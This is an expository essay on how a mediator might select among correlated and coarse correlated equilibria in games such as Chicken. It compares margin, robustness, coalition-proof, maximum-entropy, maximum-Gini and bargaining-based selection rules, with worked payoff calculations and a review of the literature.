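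The note adapts an example from *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012), which starts with a coordination game, adds a copy of each action, and subtracts a penalty from the copies' payoffs. The lottery over the penalized copies remains a CCE for any penalty up to $1/2$. The paper also describes a game in which the two players always get the same payoff and eliminating dominated actions leaves a single outcome, yet a lottery that puts equal probability on the three diagonal cells is still a CCE.

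A manager who maximized the smallest margin would not choose the bad lottery in the four-action game, because a coin flip between "both play 1" and "both play 3" has a margin of 1.5 and gives each player a payoff of 3. But in the 1978 game, the manager would choose a lottery with a positive margin. Every such lottery includes a recommendation that some player would rather disobey, because the only CE is top-left, which has a margin of zero.

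If players can back out after opening the envelope, the manager should consider only CEs. In the 1978 game this leaves only top-left, which is worse for both players than the fair coin. In Chicken this restriction excludes nothing, because the CEs and CCEs are the same.

The manager may also want obeying to be clearly better than disobeying, not just as good. The margin is what a player expects to lose by disobeying a recommendation after hearing it. In the Chicken lotteries above, a driver told to dare always loses 1 by yielding. A driver told to yield loses $(4x-1)/(1-x)$ by daring, which is 0 in the 5.25 lottery, $1/2$ in the 5 lottery, 1 when $x=2/5$, and 2 in the coin flip. The smallest loss from disobeying is therefore 1 both in the coin flip and in the lottery with $x=2/5$, so the two are equally safe on this measure, but the lottery with $x=2/5$ gives each driver 4.8 instead of 4.5.

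The same quantity shows how accurately the manager has to know the payoffs. If each payoff could be wrong by up to $\delta$, the difference between two expected payoffs could be wrong by up to $2\delta$. The 4.8 lottery therefore remains an equilibrium if no payoff is off by more than $1/2$, and the 5 lottery if none is off by more than $1/4$. The one-sided Nash equilibria tolerate errors of up to $1/2$, like the 4.8 lottery, because a driver told to dare would lose 1 by yielding and a driver told to yield would lose 2 by daring, but the margin did not reflect this.

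### Slips and garbled messages

Players may also disobey by accident, and the manager may send the wrong recommendation. Suppose two partners each approve or reject a project, and each gets 1 if both approve and 0 otherwise. "Both reject" is an equilibrium, because neither partner gains by approving alone. But if there is any chance the other partner will approve by mistake, approving is better. A manager seems to have little reason to recommend an equilibrium that depends on mistakes being impossible.

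Myerson (1986), in *Acceptable and predominant correlated equilibria*, called a CE acceptable if it is stable when every player has an infinitesimal chance of taking any available action by mistake. A CE is acceptable if and only if it never recommends an unacceptable action, so the manager only has to check it against a list of those actions. In the partners' game, rejecting is unacceptable. Myerson finds the unacceptable actions by computing vectors called codomination systems, which extend the idea of a dominated action. Deleting these actions and repeating the test on the smaller game leads to what he calls predominant equilibria, and every game has at least one.

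The hard part is deciding which slips are plausible. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Kline, Huang and Man, 2026) uses a game from earlier work that shows how much depends on this decision. Each of two players can stay out, show heads or show tails. If either stays out, both get zero. If both show a face, row gets 1 and column gets −2 when the faces match, and row gets −2 and column gets 1 when they differ. The players together lose 1 whenever both show a face, so no CE has them both do so.

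One CE tells a randomly chosen player to stay out and the other to show heads or tails with equal probability. The player told to stay out would expect to lose $1/2$ by showing a face instead. The player told to show a face gets zero whether or not they follow the recommendation, unless the other player shows a face by mistake.

This equilibrium is acceptable under Myerson's definition. Row needs to believe that if column slips, column will probably show whichever side the manager told row to show. The definition allows this belief for both heads and tails, because slips can depend on everything the manager recommended. It requires only that slips by larger groups be much rarer than slips by smaller ones.

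But column hears "stay out" in both cases and can't know which way to slip. Dhillon and Mertens (1996), in *Perfect correlated equilibria*, dealt with this kind of inconsistency by building the manager's messages into the game and requiring a perfect equilibrium of the resulting game. In a perfect equilibrium, players' strategies remain optimal against some pattern of small, independent slips. If the manager sends only recommended actions, column's slips after "stay out" must have the same odds whatever row has heard. Row then won't be willing to show heads in one case and tails in the other, so the only equilibrium left is for both always to stay out.

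Kline and colleagues put the errors in the manager's lottery. They call a CE $p$ correlated perfect if there is a sequence of distributions $p^1, p^2, \dots$ that approaches $p$, gives every joint action positive probability, and satisfies

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p^n(j,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(j,a_{-i})-u_i(k,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

for every $n$, every player $i$, every alternative $k$ and every action $j$ that $p$ sometimes recommends to $i$. All the players interpret a surprise using the same slightly garbled lottery.

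In the heads-or-tails game, this test removes the equilibrium in which either player may have to show a face. A garbled lottery will sometimes tell both players to show one, and they then lose 1 between them, so at least one of them would sometimes rather stay out. The test keeps the equilibrium in which only row ever shows a face, because the manager's errors might mostly produce matching faces, which are good for row. Column needs no reason to obey a recommendation to show a face, because this equilibrium never gives column one.

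| Test | Both always stay out | Only one particular player ever shows a face | Either player may show a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Perfect, with recommended actions only | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Correlated perfect | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last row also shows that a mixture of correlated perfect equilibria need not be correlated perfect. A manager who tosses a coin to decide which player will show a face is mixing two correlated perfect equilibria, but the mixture is not correlated perfect. Kline and colleagues prove that the set of correlated perfect equilibria is a finite union of convex pieces, so maximizing a total or a margin over it means searching each piece separately.

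They give a way to check an equilibrium without searching for a sequence of errors. Each player adopts a plan for disobeying, which may replace only actions that the equilibrium sometimes recommends. The equilibrium fails if and only if some combination of plans has a total gain that is never negative and is positive for at least one joint action. In the heads-or-tails game, both players can plan to stay out whenever the manager tells them to show a face. Their total gain is 1 if both were told to show a face and zero otherwise, so the equilibrium fails. The result depends only on which actions the manager ever recommends to each player, not on the probabilities.

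The right test depends on where the mistakes come from. Independent mistakes seem natural if players sometimes make mistakes when acting, but a single garbled lottery is more realistic if one faulty system sends all the messages. Kline and colleagues also object that independent mistakes let players explain the same surprise in incompatible ways. In their three-player example, player 1 attributes a surprise to player 2's mistake while player 2 attributes it to player 1's, and they disagree about what player 3 is doing. A common lottery rules out such incompatible explanations.

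When players slip independently, the manager may also need a richer set of messages, because Dhillon and Mertens found that recommending actions directly may not be enough to produce every perfect correlated equilibrium. Listing the same action twice in the payoff table can make more equilibria pass the version of the test that allows only recommended actions, because the manager can use the two names as different messages. Duplicates don't affect whether an equilibrium is correlated perfect.

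None of these tests removes any equilibrium in Chicken. Every equilibrium passes the last one because the manager can mix in a tiny share of the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives every joint action positive probability and leaves both drivers willing to obey. Even the 5.25 lottery passes, though a driver told to yield gains nothing by obeying. The tests require only that the players would still obey under some pattern of rare errors. If the manager's errors make mutual yielding slightly more common, a driver told to yield should dare. Under the 4.8 lottery, disobeying any recommendation lowers a driver's expected payoff by 1, so drivers would still obey under every pattern of sufficiently rare errors, and these tests add nothing when the manager can find such a lottery.

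### Players who leave together

So far, each player has considered leaving only on their own, but the drivers might also talk to each other and replace the manager's lottery with one they both prefer. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, work through an example with the payoffs used here for Chicken. The 5 lottery is a CE, but the drivers can agree to use the 5.25 lottery instead. Both gain, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement.

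This conflicts with the margin criterion. Moreno and Wooders show that in a two-player game, an equilibrium is safe from such agreements if and only if no other CE is better for both players. In Chicken, the safe equilibria are the mixtures of the 5.25 lottery with one of the one-sided outcomes. In each, at least one driver would do just as well by staying out and always daring, so the smallest margin is zero. Both drivers would therefore like to replace any lottery that gives each of them a positive margin.

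The manager therefore has to judge whether individual or joint refusal is the greater danger. Drivers who meet once at a crossing can't negotiate a new lottery, so a margin against individual refusal is worth having. Two governments can negotiate a new one, and both would gain by jointly refusing the environmental agency's abatement lottery.

Moreno and Wooders describe a joint deviation as hiring a second manager. The members of a group give the second manager their unopened envelopes. The second manager reads the recommendations, draws new ones, and sends them to the group, while everyone else still obeys the original manager. In a strong correlated equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off this way.

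Requiring a strong equilibrium is too demanding. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out mutual defection because both players would gain by switching to mutual cooperation, even though each would then want to break that agreement. In Chicken, only the two one-sided Nash equilibria are strong. The driver who always dares gets 7 and can't do better under any agreement. Under every other equilibrium, both drivers could gain from some joint plan. For example, both would do better by always yielding than by using the lottery that gives each of them 5.25. A manager who required a strong equilibrium would therefore have to recommend one of the two most unequal equilibria in the game.

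A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium has to withstand only agreements that would last. A single player's deviation always counts. A larger group's deviation counts if no smaller group within it could then gain from a further deviation that also counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint switch from mutual defection to mutual cooperation doesn't count, because either player could then gain by defecting. The switch therefore doesn't disqualify mutual defection.

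Moreno and Wooders assume that players make their agreements before hearing the recommendations. An earlier definition, by Einy and Peleg, considers agreements made afterwards. The 5 lottery is safe under that definition, because a driver who has heard "dare" expects 7 and won't agree to start again.

Players can sometimes coordinate without a second manager. Moreno and Wooders give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If both enter, each gets −2. If one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither enters, both get zero. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each firm enters half the time and expects −1/2. Suppose the firms first announce their intentions simultaneously, each saying "enter" with probability $3/4$. If the announcements differ, each firm does what it announced. Otherwise, both play the mixed equilibrium. Each firm now expects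 −5/16, so both have a reason to leave the original equilibrium, even though the announcements aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

With three players, two can also coordinate against the third. Suppose each player shows heads or tails. If all three faces match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. Players 1 and 2 can both gain by leaving any Nash equilibrium and agreeing on a face. In the only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium, they show the same face, chosen by a coin flip, while player 3 chooses by a separate coin flip. Each player's expected payoff is zero, and no group can do better.

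Pelosse's *Correlated Equilibrium Strategies with Multiple Independent Randomization Devices* develops this idea of separate lotteries for separate groups, such as rival alliances of companies or countries. Each group has its own mediator, whose lottery has to suit the members given what the other groups are doing. The matching-pennies solution is an ordinary CE, as Moreno and Wooders treat it, because one manager can toss both coins and no player gains by disobeying. Pelosse, however, describes it as outside the ordinary set of CEs. Requiring separate lotteries is still a useful restriction when there is no single manager whom every group trusts.

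Every two-player game has a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium. For larger games, Moreno and Wooders give a sufficient condition. They repeatedly eliminate strictly dominated actions until none remain. If some lottery over the remaining joint actions is at least as good for every player as any other such lottery, it is coalition-proof. The condition covers every game in which elimination leaves a single joint action. But whenever it holds, some remaining joint action is also at least as good for every player as any of the others, so the players have little reason to disagree about which to choose.

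Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In one that Moreno and Wooders analyse, players A, B and C in effect each name one of the other two. If two players name each other, they form a pair and the third gets nothing. A gets 3 with B and 2 with C, B gets 3 with C and 2 with A, and C gets 3 with A and 2 with B.

Suppose the manager chooses each pair with probability $1/3$ and tells the remaining player to name either of the others with equal probability. Each player expects $5/3$, and a player who stays out can get at most 1.5, so everyone has a margin of $1/6$. But A and C could agree to name each other whatever the manager says, which would give A 2 and C 3. Neither would gain by breaking this agreement. C could not do better, and although A would prefer to pair with B, A would average only 1.5 by naming B, because B names A only half the time.

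Moreno and Wooders prove that in every CE of this game, the player with the lowest payoff can approach the one who likes them best as a partner, and both will gain from an agreement that neither wants to break. The manager can still choose a lottery that no player would leave on their own, but has to hope that the players can't talk to each other before the draw.

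## Recommend the distribution that assumes least

Each of the rules so far requires the manager to judge something, such as how much a unit of payoff is worth to each player, what would happen without an agreement, or how large a bribe somebody might offer. Two managers who judge differently will announce different lotteries, and drivers who follow different managers may crash. A rule that needed no such judgment would let separate parties reach the same answer independently.

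The manager's rule would have to return exactly one distribution in every game and ignore the units of each player's payoffs, because separate parties may use different ones. Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest total payoff can leave ties, and the answer can change when one player's payoffs are rescaled. Marris and colleagues therefore propose choosing the equilibrium closest to giving every joint action the same probability.

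### Two ways to measure spread

The proposal has a predecessor. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, recommend the CE with the greatest entropy,

$$H(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{1}{p(a)}.$$

Entropy is zero when one joint action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Maximizing it is an idea from statistics. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for choosing the highest-entropy distribution that fits what is known. Any other choice would assume information that nobody has.

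Marris and colleagues found entropy slow to maximize in large games and replaced it with Gini impurity, $1-\sum_a p(a)^2$. This is the probability that two independent draws from the lottery give different joint actions. The manager solves

$$\max_p\; 1-\sum_a p(a)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k,$$

with the probabilities nonnegative and summing to one. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the most that any player may expect to gain by staying out, so $\varepsilon=0$ gives the CCEs. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, which makes this a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

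The answer is unique because the objective is strictly concave. Suppose two different CCEs, $p$ and $q$, both had the highest impurity. Their average is also a CCE, and

$$\sum_a\Big(\frac{p(a)+q(a)}{2}\Big)^2=\frac12\sum_a p(a)^2+\frac12\sum_a q(a)^2-\frac14\sum_a\big(p(a)-q(a)\big)^2.$$

The last term is positive, so the average has a smaller sum of squares and a higher impurity than either, which is a contradiction. An answer always exists because every game has a CCE. The units of the payoffs don't affect it, because the objective contains no payoffs and rescaling a player's payoffs leaves the set of CCEs unchanged. Marris and colleagues prove this for each player separately, although a nonzero tolerance must be rescaled along with that player's payoffs.

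Any strictly concave function of the probabilities that treats all joint actions alike, such as entropy, would meet the same requirements as Gini impurity. Two parties who agree to be neutral therefore still have to agree on how to measure spread.

### What the drivers get

In Chicken, the manager cannot make all four joint actions equally likely, because each one-sided outcome has to be at least twice as likely as a crash. The most even lottery makes it exactly twice as likely. If $x$ is the probability of a crash, each one-sided outcome has probability $2x$ and both drivers yield with probability $1-5x$. The sum of squares is

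$$x^2+2(2x)^2+(1-5x)^2=34x^2-10x+1,$$

which is smallest at $x=5/34$. Both drivers dare with probability 5/34, each dares alone with probability 10/34, and both yield with probability 9/34. Each driver's expected payoff is $144/34$, about 4.24.

That is less than the 4.67 they would get in the mixed Nash equilibrium, with no manager. The lottery is equivalent to using the mixed Nash equilibrium about 60% of the time and the 3.6 lottery, the worst even-handed equilibrium in the game, about 40% of the time. It also gives drivers no strict incentive to take part, because a driver would do equally well by staying out and always yielding. Marris and colleagues prove that, except in trivial games, the maximum-Gini choice always lies on the boundary of the set, where some player is indifferent.

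Maximizing entropy gives nearly the same result. Ortiz and colleagues show that the solution has the form

$$p(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_i\sum_{k\ne a_i}\lambda_{i,a_i,k}\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\Big),$$

where each weight $\lambda$ is nonnegative and can be positive only if the player is indifferent between obeying and switching to $k$. In Chicken, the only positive weight is on switching from "dare" to "yield", and it is the same for both drivers. The probabilities of a crash, a one-sided outcome and mutual yielding are then proportional to $e^{-4\lambda}$, $e^{\lambda}$ and 1. A driver told to dare is indifferent if $e^{5\lambda}=2$, which makes the probabilities about 14.8%, 29.7% for each driver, and 25.8%. Each driver expects 4.22.

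With ten players and two actions each, this form needs only 20 weights to determine all 1,024 probabilities. But it works only if the chosen equilibrium gives every joint action a positive probability. That is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The Gini program doesn't require this condition.

The harm from spreading probability is clearer at the crossing with traffic lights, where the maximum-Gini lottery sends both drivers in about one time in 298. These crashes exactly cancel the gains from going alone, so each driver's expected payoff is zero, compared with $1/2$ if the lights alternate. A manager who recommended this lottery would cause crashes only to make the probabilities more equal.

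### Who wants an unpredictable lottery?

Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum-entropy equilibrium can have a lower total payoff than other equilibria, but they argue for it on other grounds, including concealment. If a player may move to another correlated equilibrium only when the distribution of the other players' actions stays the same, no such move from the maximum-entropy equilibrium makes the player's action harder to predict from the others' actions.

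Concealment is valuable in matching pennies, where a predictable player loses. But in Chicken, a driver who is about to dare wants the other to know it, and the 5.25 lottery works because the drivers never both dare under it. Whether concealment helps the players depends on the game, so it can't justify using the same rule in every game.

A stronger case for entropy concerns prediction. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, extend the idea to games with many stages and consider someone forecasting what the players will do. They score the forecast by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster knows only that the players are in some correlated equilibrium, predicting the maximum-entropy one gives the smallest worst-case expected loss.

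A forecaster spreads probability because the players may do any of several things, but the manager decides which lottery they will face. If the manager knows the consequences of each choice, being unsure which to make is no reason to choose at random. The neutral rule is more attractive if the manager doesn't know which outcomes are good, but then the manager would also struggle to check the equilibrium conditions, which depend on the same payoffs.

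### From uniform play to the strictest equilibrium

The tolerance offers a way to move away from the 4.24 lottery. A positive tolerance allows more spread, but then some player may gain by staying out. A negative one requires every player to lose at least that much by staying out, so it works like the required margin that a manager might set against bribes. In Chicken, the family looks like this:

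| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Both dare | Each dares alone | Both yield | Payoff to each driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.75 |
| 1/8 | 19.9% | 27.2% | 25.7% | 3.99 |
| 0 | 14.7% | 29.4% | 26.5% | 4.24 |
| −5/14 | 0% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 4.93 |
| −1/2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 4.50 |

At the highest tolerance, the drivers' actions are completely random, and each driver could gain 1/4 by always yielding. The lowest tolerance gives the coin flip, the strictest equilibrium in the game. Payoffs in Chicken rise as the tolerance falls to −5/14, then drop as it falls further. The strictest member of the family therefore doesn't have the highest payoff in Chicken, contrary to Marris and colleagues' description.

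The negative tolerances improve on the 4.24 lottery mainly by making crashes rarer, which a manager could do more directly. Requiring a margin of 1/3 and then maximizing Gini impurity gives each driver 4.88, while maximizing the total payoff with the same margin gives each driver 5. The manager also has to choose the tolerance, which requires the kind of judgment the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Two names for the same action

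Neutrality between joint actions also depends on how the table lists them. Suppose it splits row's only way of daring, driving on, into "drive on with the radio on" and "drive on with the radio off". Nothing on the road has changed, but there are now six joint actions instead of four, and row dares in four of them.

The most even lottery splits the probability equally between the two copies. If $x$ is again the probability of a crash, $r$ and $c$ are the probabilities that only row or only column dares, and $y$ is the probability that both yield, the manager now minimizes

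$$\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{r^2}{2}+c^2+y^2$$

under the same equilibrium conditions as before. The answer is $x=2/15$, $r=6/15$, $c=4/15$ and $y=3/15$. Row's expected payoff rises to 4.53 and column's falls to 3.87.

| Actions in the table | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One "dare" and one "yield" each | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Row has a second "yield" | 4.21 | 4.90 |
| Row has a second "dare" | 4.53 | 3.87 |
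| Both have a second "dare" | 3.95 | 3.95 |

If the drivers supply their own lists of actions, each gains by listing "dare" twice, whatever the other does. If both do this, both end up worse off than if neither had, as in the prisoner's dilemma. As they add more copies, the manager's choice approaches the 3.6 lottery. So separate parties can disagree about what counts as one action, even though the rule is meant to help them agree.

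The manager can delete exact copies, but that doesn't settle what to do with actions that are almost the same. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) deals with both by measuring spread with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar a player's actions are. In the version used there, if all actions are either exact copies or completely different, the measure adds up the copies' probabilities and then squares the total. The method uses this measure to find a target distribution for each player, then chooses the CCE closest to the joint distribution in which players follow their targets independently. In Chicken, this gives the 4.22 lottery however many copies the drivers list.

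The repair has two drawbacks. Two actions count as similar if the player's own payoffs from them are close, even if the other players' payoffs are very different. Closeness also depends on the units of those payoffs, so when some actions are near-copies, the rule is scale invariant only if the manager adjusts the cutoff to match the units.

Copies are a practical concern for Liu and colleagues, who rate language models through a game in which one player picks a prompt and two others pick models to answer it. Anyone who can submit prompts can add many copies of those on which a particular model does badly. In a test with 17 models and 500 prompts, the researchers added up to 500 redundant prompts aimed at the top-ranked model. Its rank fell sharply under the standard Elo ratings, which reflect average performance, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings based on affinity entropy.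 With ordinary entropy instead, the equilibrium rankings changed as copies were added.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses by strictness instead of spread. It minimizes the largest expected gain from any fixed deviation, records the gains that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the remaining deviations. Copying an action only repeats an existing inequality, so it doesn't change the result. Several distributions may remain, but each deviation has the same expected gain under all of them, which is enough for a rating. In Chicken, only the coin flip remains. Two of the people behind this rule had proposed maximum Gini in 2021, and they turned to strictness when they needed a rule that nobody could manipulate by adding copies.

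### Exploration instead of payoff

The best defence of the maximum-Gini rule is that Marris and colleagues designed it for a task in which the immediate payoff matters less. Their training algorithm, Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles, starts with one policy for each player, meaning a complete plan for playing the game. It then repeats three steps:

1. Tabulate the payoffs of all the policies found so far.
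2. Choose an equilibrium of that table with a selection rule.
3. Find each player's best policy against the others' play in that equilibrium, and add it to the table.

The algorithm stops when no player can gain from a new policy. The chosen equilibrium of the table is then also an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must eventually stop because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, but in the worst case it takes exponentially long.

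Here the selection rule determines which opponents each player trains against. If the rule always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in an unfinished table, the players may never discover the policies that would lead to a better equilibrium. A more even lottery trains each new policy against a wider range of opponents.

In 2021, Marris and colleagues compared rules on three small games. They computed payoffs and best responses exactly and ran each experiment for up to six hours. In three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with four cards, the players' payoffs always sum to zero. In Trade Comm, two players each receive one of three items in secret, send each other one signal, and then choose a trade. Both get 1 if their trades are compatible and 0 otherwise. In Sheriff, a smuggler offers bribes to a sheriff, who decides whether to search the cargo.

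They also tested two rules from evolutionary game theory. Projected replicator dynamics approximates a Nash equilibrium, and α-Rank weights joint policies by how often an evolutionary process visits them in the long run. The results for the version of the algorithm that aims at a CCE were as follows:

| Selection rule | Kuhn poker | Trade Comm | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Gini | Equilibrium | Best total | Best total |
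| Greatest total, ties broken at random | Equilibrium | Best total | Equilibrium with a lower total |
| Strictest equilibrium | Equilibrium | Best total | Best total not reached in time |
| Random corner of the set | Equilibrium | Best total | Many new policies, few of them useful |
| α-Rank | Equilibrium, but slowly | Good result | Best total |
| Projected replicator dynamics | Equilibrium | Little progress | Best total |

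The Sheriff result supports the defence, because the greatest-total rule failed to find the greatest total. Maximum Gini did well in all three games. But α-Rank, which isn't designed to find a CCE, also did well in both games where cooperation pays, so the experiments don't show that players need maximum Gini. A maximum-Gini variant with a small positive tolerance failed in Trade Comm. Marris and colleagues left out maximum entropy because it was too hard to compute on large tables, though they expected it to perform similarly.

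Players in Sheriff can also gain a lot by signing up in advance. The smuggler gets 13.64 and the sheriff 2 in the CCE with the greatest total, compared with 0.82 for the smuggler and 0 for the sheriff in the best CE.

Copies matter in this setting too, because the algorithm often finds the same policy again, and the experiments kept the repeats. Marris and colleagues explain how to merge repeated policies to save computation, but their formula weights each merged policy by its number of copies, so the repeats still affect the lottery.

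Marris and colleagues also evaluated the finished policies using the greatest-total equilibrium, whichever rule had guided the training. This suggests using a neutral rule to help find the options and a rule that considers payoffs to choose among them. A manager who already has the complete payoff table, as in Chicken, has no options left to find.

In their overview *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), from the same DeepMind team, listed the rule's advantages as uniqueness, scale invariance and ease of computation. They wrote that solution concepts still gave no fully satisfactory answer in games with many players and mixed motives. For those games, they were also trying to teach agents general skills such as negotiating and forming teams.

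### Axioms that return the whole set

Nash derived his bargaining rule from conditions that seemed reasonable on their own. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) gives conditions of this kind, but they lead to the whole set of equilibria, so they do not provide a neutral choice among CCEs.

Brandl considers procedures that return a set of distributions for every game. The set must never be empty, must contain all mixtures of its members, and must not lose a distribution in the limit when payoffs change gradually. There are three further conditions:

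- **Consistency:** if the procedure returns a distribution in two games with the same actions, it also returns that distribution when a lottery decides which of the two games the players face.
- **Strong consequentialism:** if an action has copies, the procedure accepts every way of dividing its probability among them, and the copies make no other difference.
- **Weak rationality:** if one action is strictly better for a player than all their others, whatever anyone else does, the manager must recommend it at least sometimes.

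Brandl proves that only one procedure satisfies all these conditions, and it returns every CCE. A parallel theorem characterizes the set of CEs. It requires that the manager never recommend a strictly dominated action, but weakens the condition on copies, so that the manager must divide an action's probability among its copies in the same proportions whatever the other players hear. If the proportions varied, a player could learn something about the others' recommendations from the name of the copy. A player still free to disobey could use that information, unlike one who had signed up in advance.

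Chicken shows why consistency rules out a single answer. In one variant of the game, row gets 4 from a crash and column gets 9 from daring alone. Daring is then better for row whatever column does, so column yields. In a second variant, row gets −4 from a crash and column gets 5 from daring alone. Yielding is then better for column whatever row does, so row dares. In both variants, the only CCE is "row dares, column yields", so every selection rule must choose it. If a fair coin decides which variant the drivers face, their expected payoffs are those of Chicken. Consistency therefore requires "row dares, column yields" to be among the answers in Chicken.

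Swapping the drivers' roles gives two more variants, which require the opposite answer as well. So no rule that always returns exactly one CCE can satisfy consistency, whether it maximizes spread, total payoff, fairness or the margin.

This is not a serious objection, because consistency is not a good test of what a manager should choose. Consistency makes sense under Brandl's interpretation, in which the conditions describe what a manager could get players to follow. A driver who would obey in either variant would also obey without knowing which variant it was. But not knowing also makes the drivers willing to follow other lotteries, including the one that pays each of them 5.25. A manager who had no alternative in either variant now has a better lottery to recommend, and good reason to recommend it.

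Brandl notes that consistency and the requirement to include all mixtures are the conditions that exclude narrower solution concepts, and suggests weakening or replacing them in future work. A different condition, weak rationality, excludes maximizing the total payoff. A procedure that returns every distribution with the greatest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium, satisfies every other condition on the list for CCEs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would always recommend cooperation, although each player does better by defecting.

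## What the rules need to know: payoff scales and the fallback

To apply most of the selection rules, a manager has to compare one player's payoffs with another's, know what the players would get without an agreement, or both. People can disagree about either, and in Chicken that disagreement can change the recommendation from "row always dares" to "column always dares".

### Column's payoffs in smaller units

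Suppose the manager records column's payoffs in units a tenth of the size, so that 7 becomes 70 and 2 becomes 20. Column behaves as before, and the set of CCEs is the same. But the 5.25 lottery now has a total of 57.75, while "column always dares" has a total of 72, so the greatest-total rule recommends that column always dare.

Under the highest-minimum rule, the manager instead has row always dare. Column now gets at least 20 in every equilibrium and row gets at most 7, so row is always the worse-off player, and always daring is best for row. The Nash bargaining solution is scale invariant, so it stays at the 5.25 lottery.

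A much smaller factor is enough to change which distribution has the greatest total. If column's payoffs are multiplied by $k$, the 5.25 lottery has a total of $5.25+5.25k$ and "column always dares" has a total of $2+7k$. The second is larger when $1.75k>3.25$, or $k>13/7$ (about 1.86). By the same reasoning, the manager switches to "row always dares" when $k$ falls below $7/13$ (about 0.54). So a manager who is confident that a unit matters to column between 0.54 and 1.86 times as much as to row can recommend the 5.25 lottery without knowing $k$ more precisely. By contrast, the highest-minimum rule's recommendation starts to change as soon as $k$ rises above 1, and it reaches "row always dares" at $k=3.5$.

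### What has to be comparable

*Social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, sorts these assumptions into levels. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* applies the levels to the problem of choosing an equilibrium. Each level is defined by the changes to the players' payoffs that should make no difference to the choice:

| Level | Changes that should not matter | What the manager can compare |
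|---|---|---|
| No comparability | $u_i \to \alpha_i u_i+\beta_i$ | Nothing between players |
| Unit comparability | $u_i \to \alpha u_i+\beta_i$ | Gains and losses |
| Full comparability | $u_i \to \alpha u_i+\beta$ | Gains, losses and levels |

The multipliers are positive. At the first level, each player has a separate multiplier and a separate constant. At the second level, all players share the same multiplier, so the manager can say whether row gains more than column loses. The manager can say whether row is worse off than column only at the third level.

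Adding 3 to all of row's payoffs shows the difference between the last two levels. Every total rises by 3, so the greatest-total rule still selects the 5.25 lottery. But row now looks better off than column, so the highest-minimum rule instead selects an equilibrium that pays row 3.3 and column 6.3 on the original scales.

The next table lists each rule's assumptions and shows how its result changes when the column player's payoffs are multiplied by ten. All payoffs are on the original scales, and the mixed Nash equilibrium is the fallback for rules that need one.

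| Rule | Before | After | Must be comparable | Needs a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 5.25, 5.25 | 2, 7 | Units | No |
| Highest minimum | 5.25, 5.25 | 7, 2 | Units and levels | No |
| Equal gains | 5.25, 5.25 | 5.52, 4.75 | Units | Yes |
| Largest smallest margin | 4.5, 4.5 | 5.33, 3.67 | Units | No |
| Nash | 5.25, 5.25 | 5.25, 5.25 | Nothing | Yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.25, 5.25 | 5.25, 5.25 | Nothing | Yes |
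| Maximum Gini | 4.24, 4.24 | 4.24, 4.24 | Nothing | No |

The margin rule requires comparing payoffs across players, even though each margin involves only one player's payoffs, because the manager has to find the smallest margin in order to maximize it. Once column's margins are ten times as large, the manager worries only about row leaving, and has row dare alone two times in three.

Even the equilibrium conditions depend on more than how each player ranks the outcomes. If row's payoff from daring alone rose from 7 to 8, row would still rank the four outcomes in the same order, but would now get 6 by staying out of the 5.25 lottery and always daring, and only 5.5 by signing up. The manager therefore has to know how strong row's preferences are relative to one another. Comparing row's preferences with column's is a further step that the equilibrium conditions don't require.

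A rule can take that step without appearing to. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* considers electric cars that share a limited supply of power. Engineers usually select the equilibrium in which every car faces the same shadow price for the scarce power, and often call it fair. With two identical cars, each gets half the supply. Multiplying the first car's costs by three doesn't change the set of equilibria, so that car can still get anything from 18% to 82%, but the equal-price rule now gives it about 66%. When each car's costs depend only on its own charging, the equal-price equilibrium is the one with the lowest total cost, so the equal-price rule makes the same comparison as the greatest-total rule.

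Whether the first car should get more depends on what the factor of three means. It might reflect a more urgent need, or the owner might have made it up. According to the paper, a planner who compares costs should therefore check that people can't gain by misreporting them, that the model can describe what people really lose, and that there is enough information to put everyone on the same scale. A manager who asked the drivers for their payoffs would struggle to meet the first condition, because drivers would exaggerate their payoffs under the greatest-total rule and understate them under the highest-minimum rule.

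Scale invariance removes both temptations, but it also discards true information about payoff scales. If the column player is driving an ambulance and its payoffs really matter ten times as much, the Nash solution still has the ambulance yield three times in four, which is hard to defend as neutral.

### Money, or a common range

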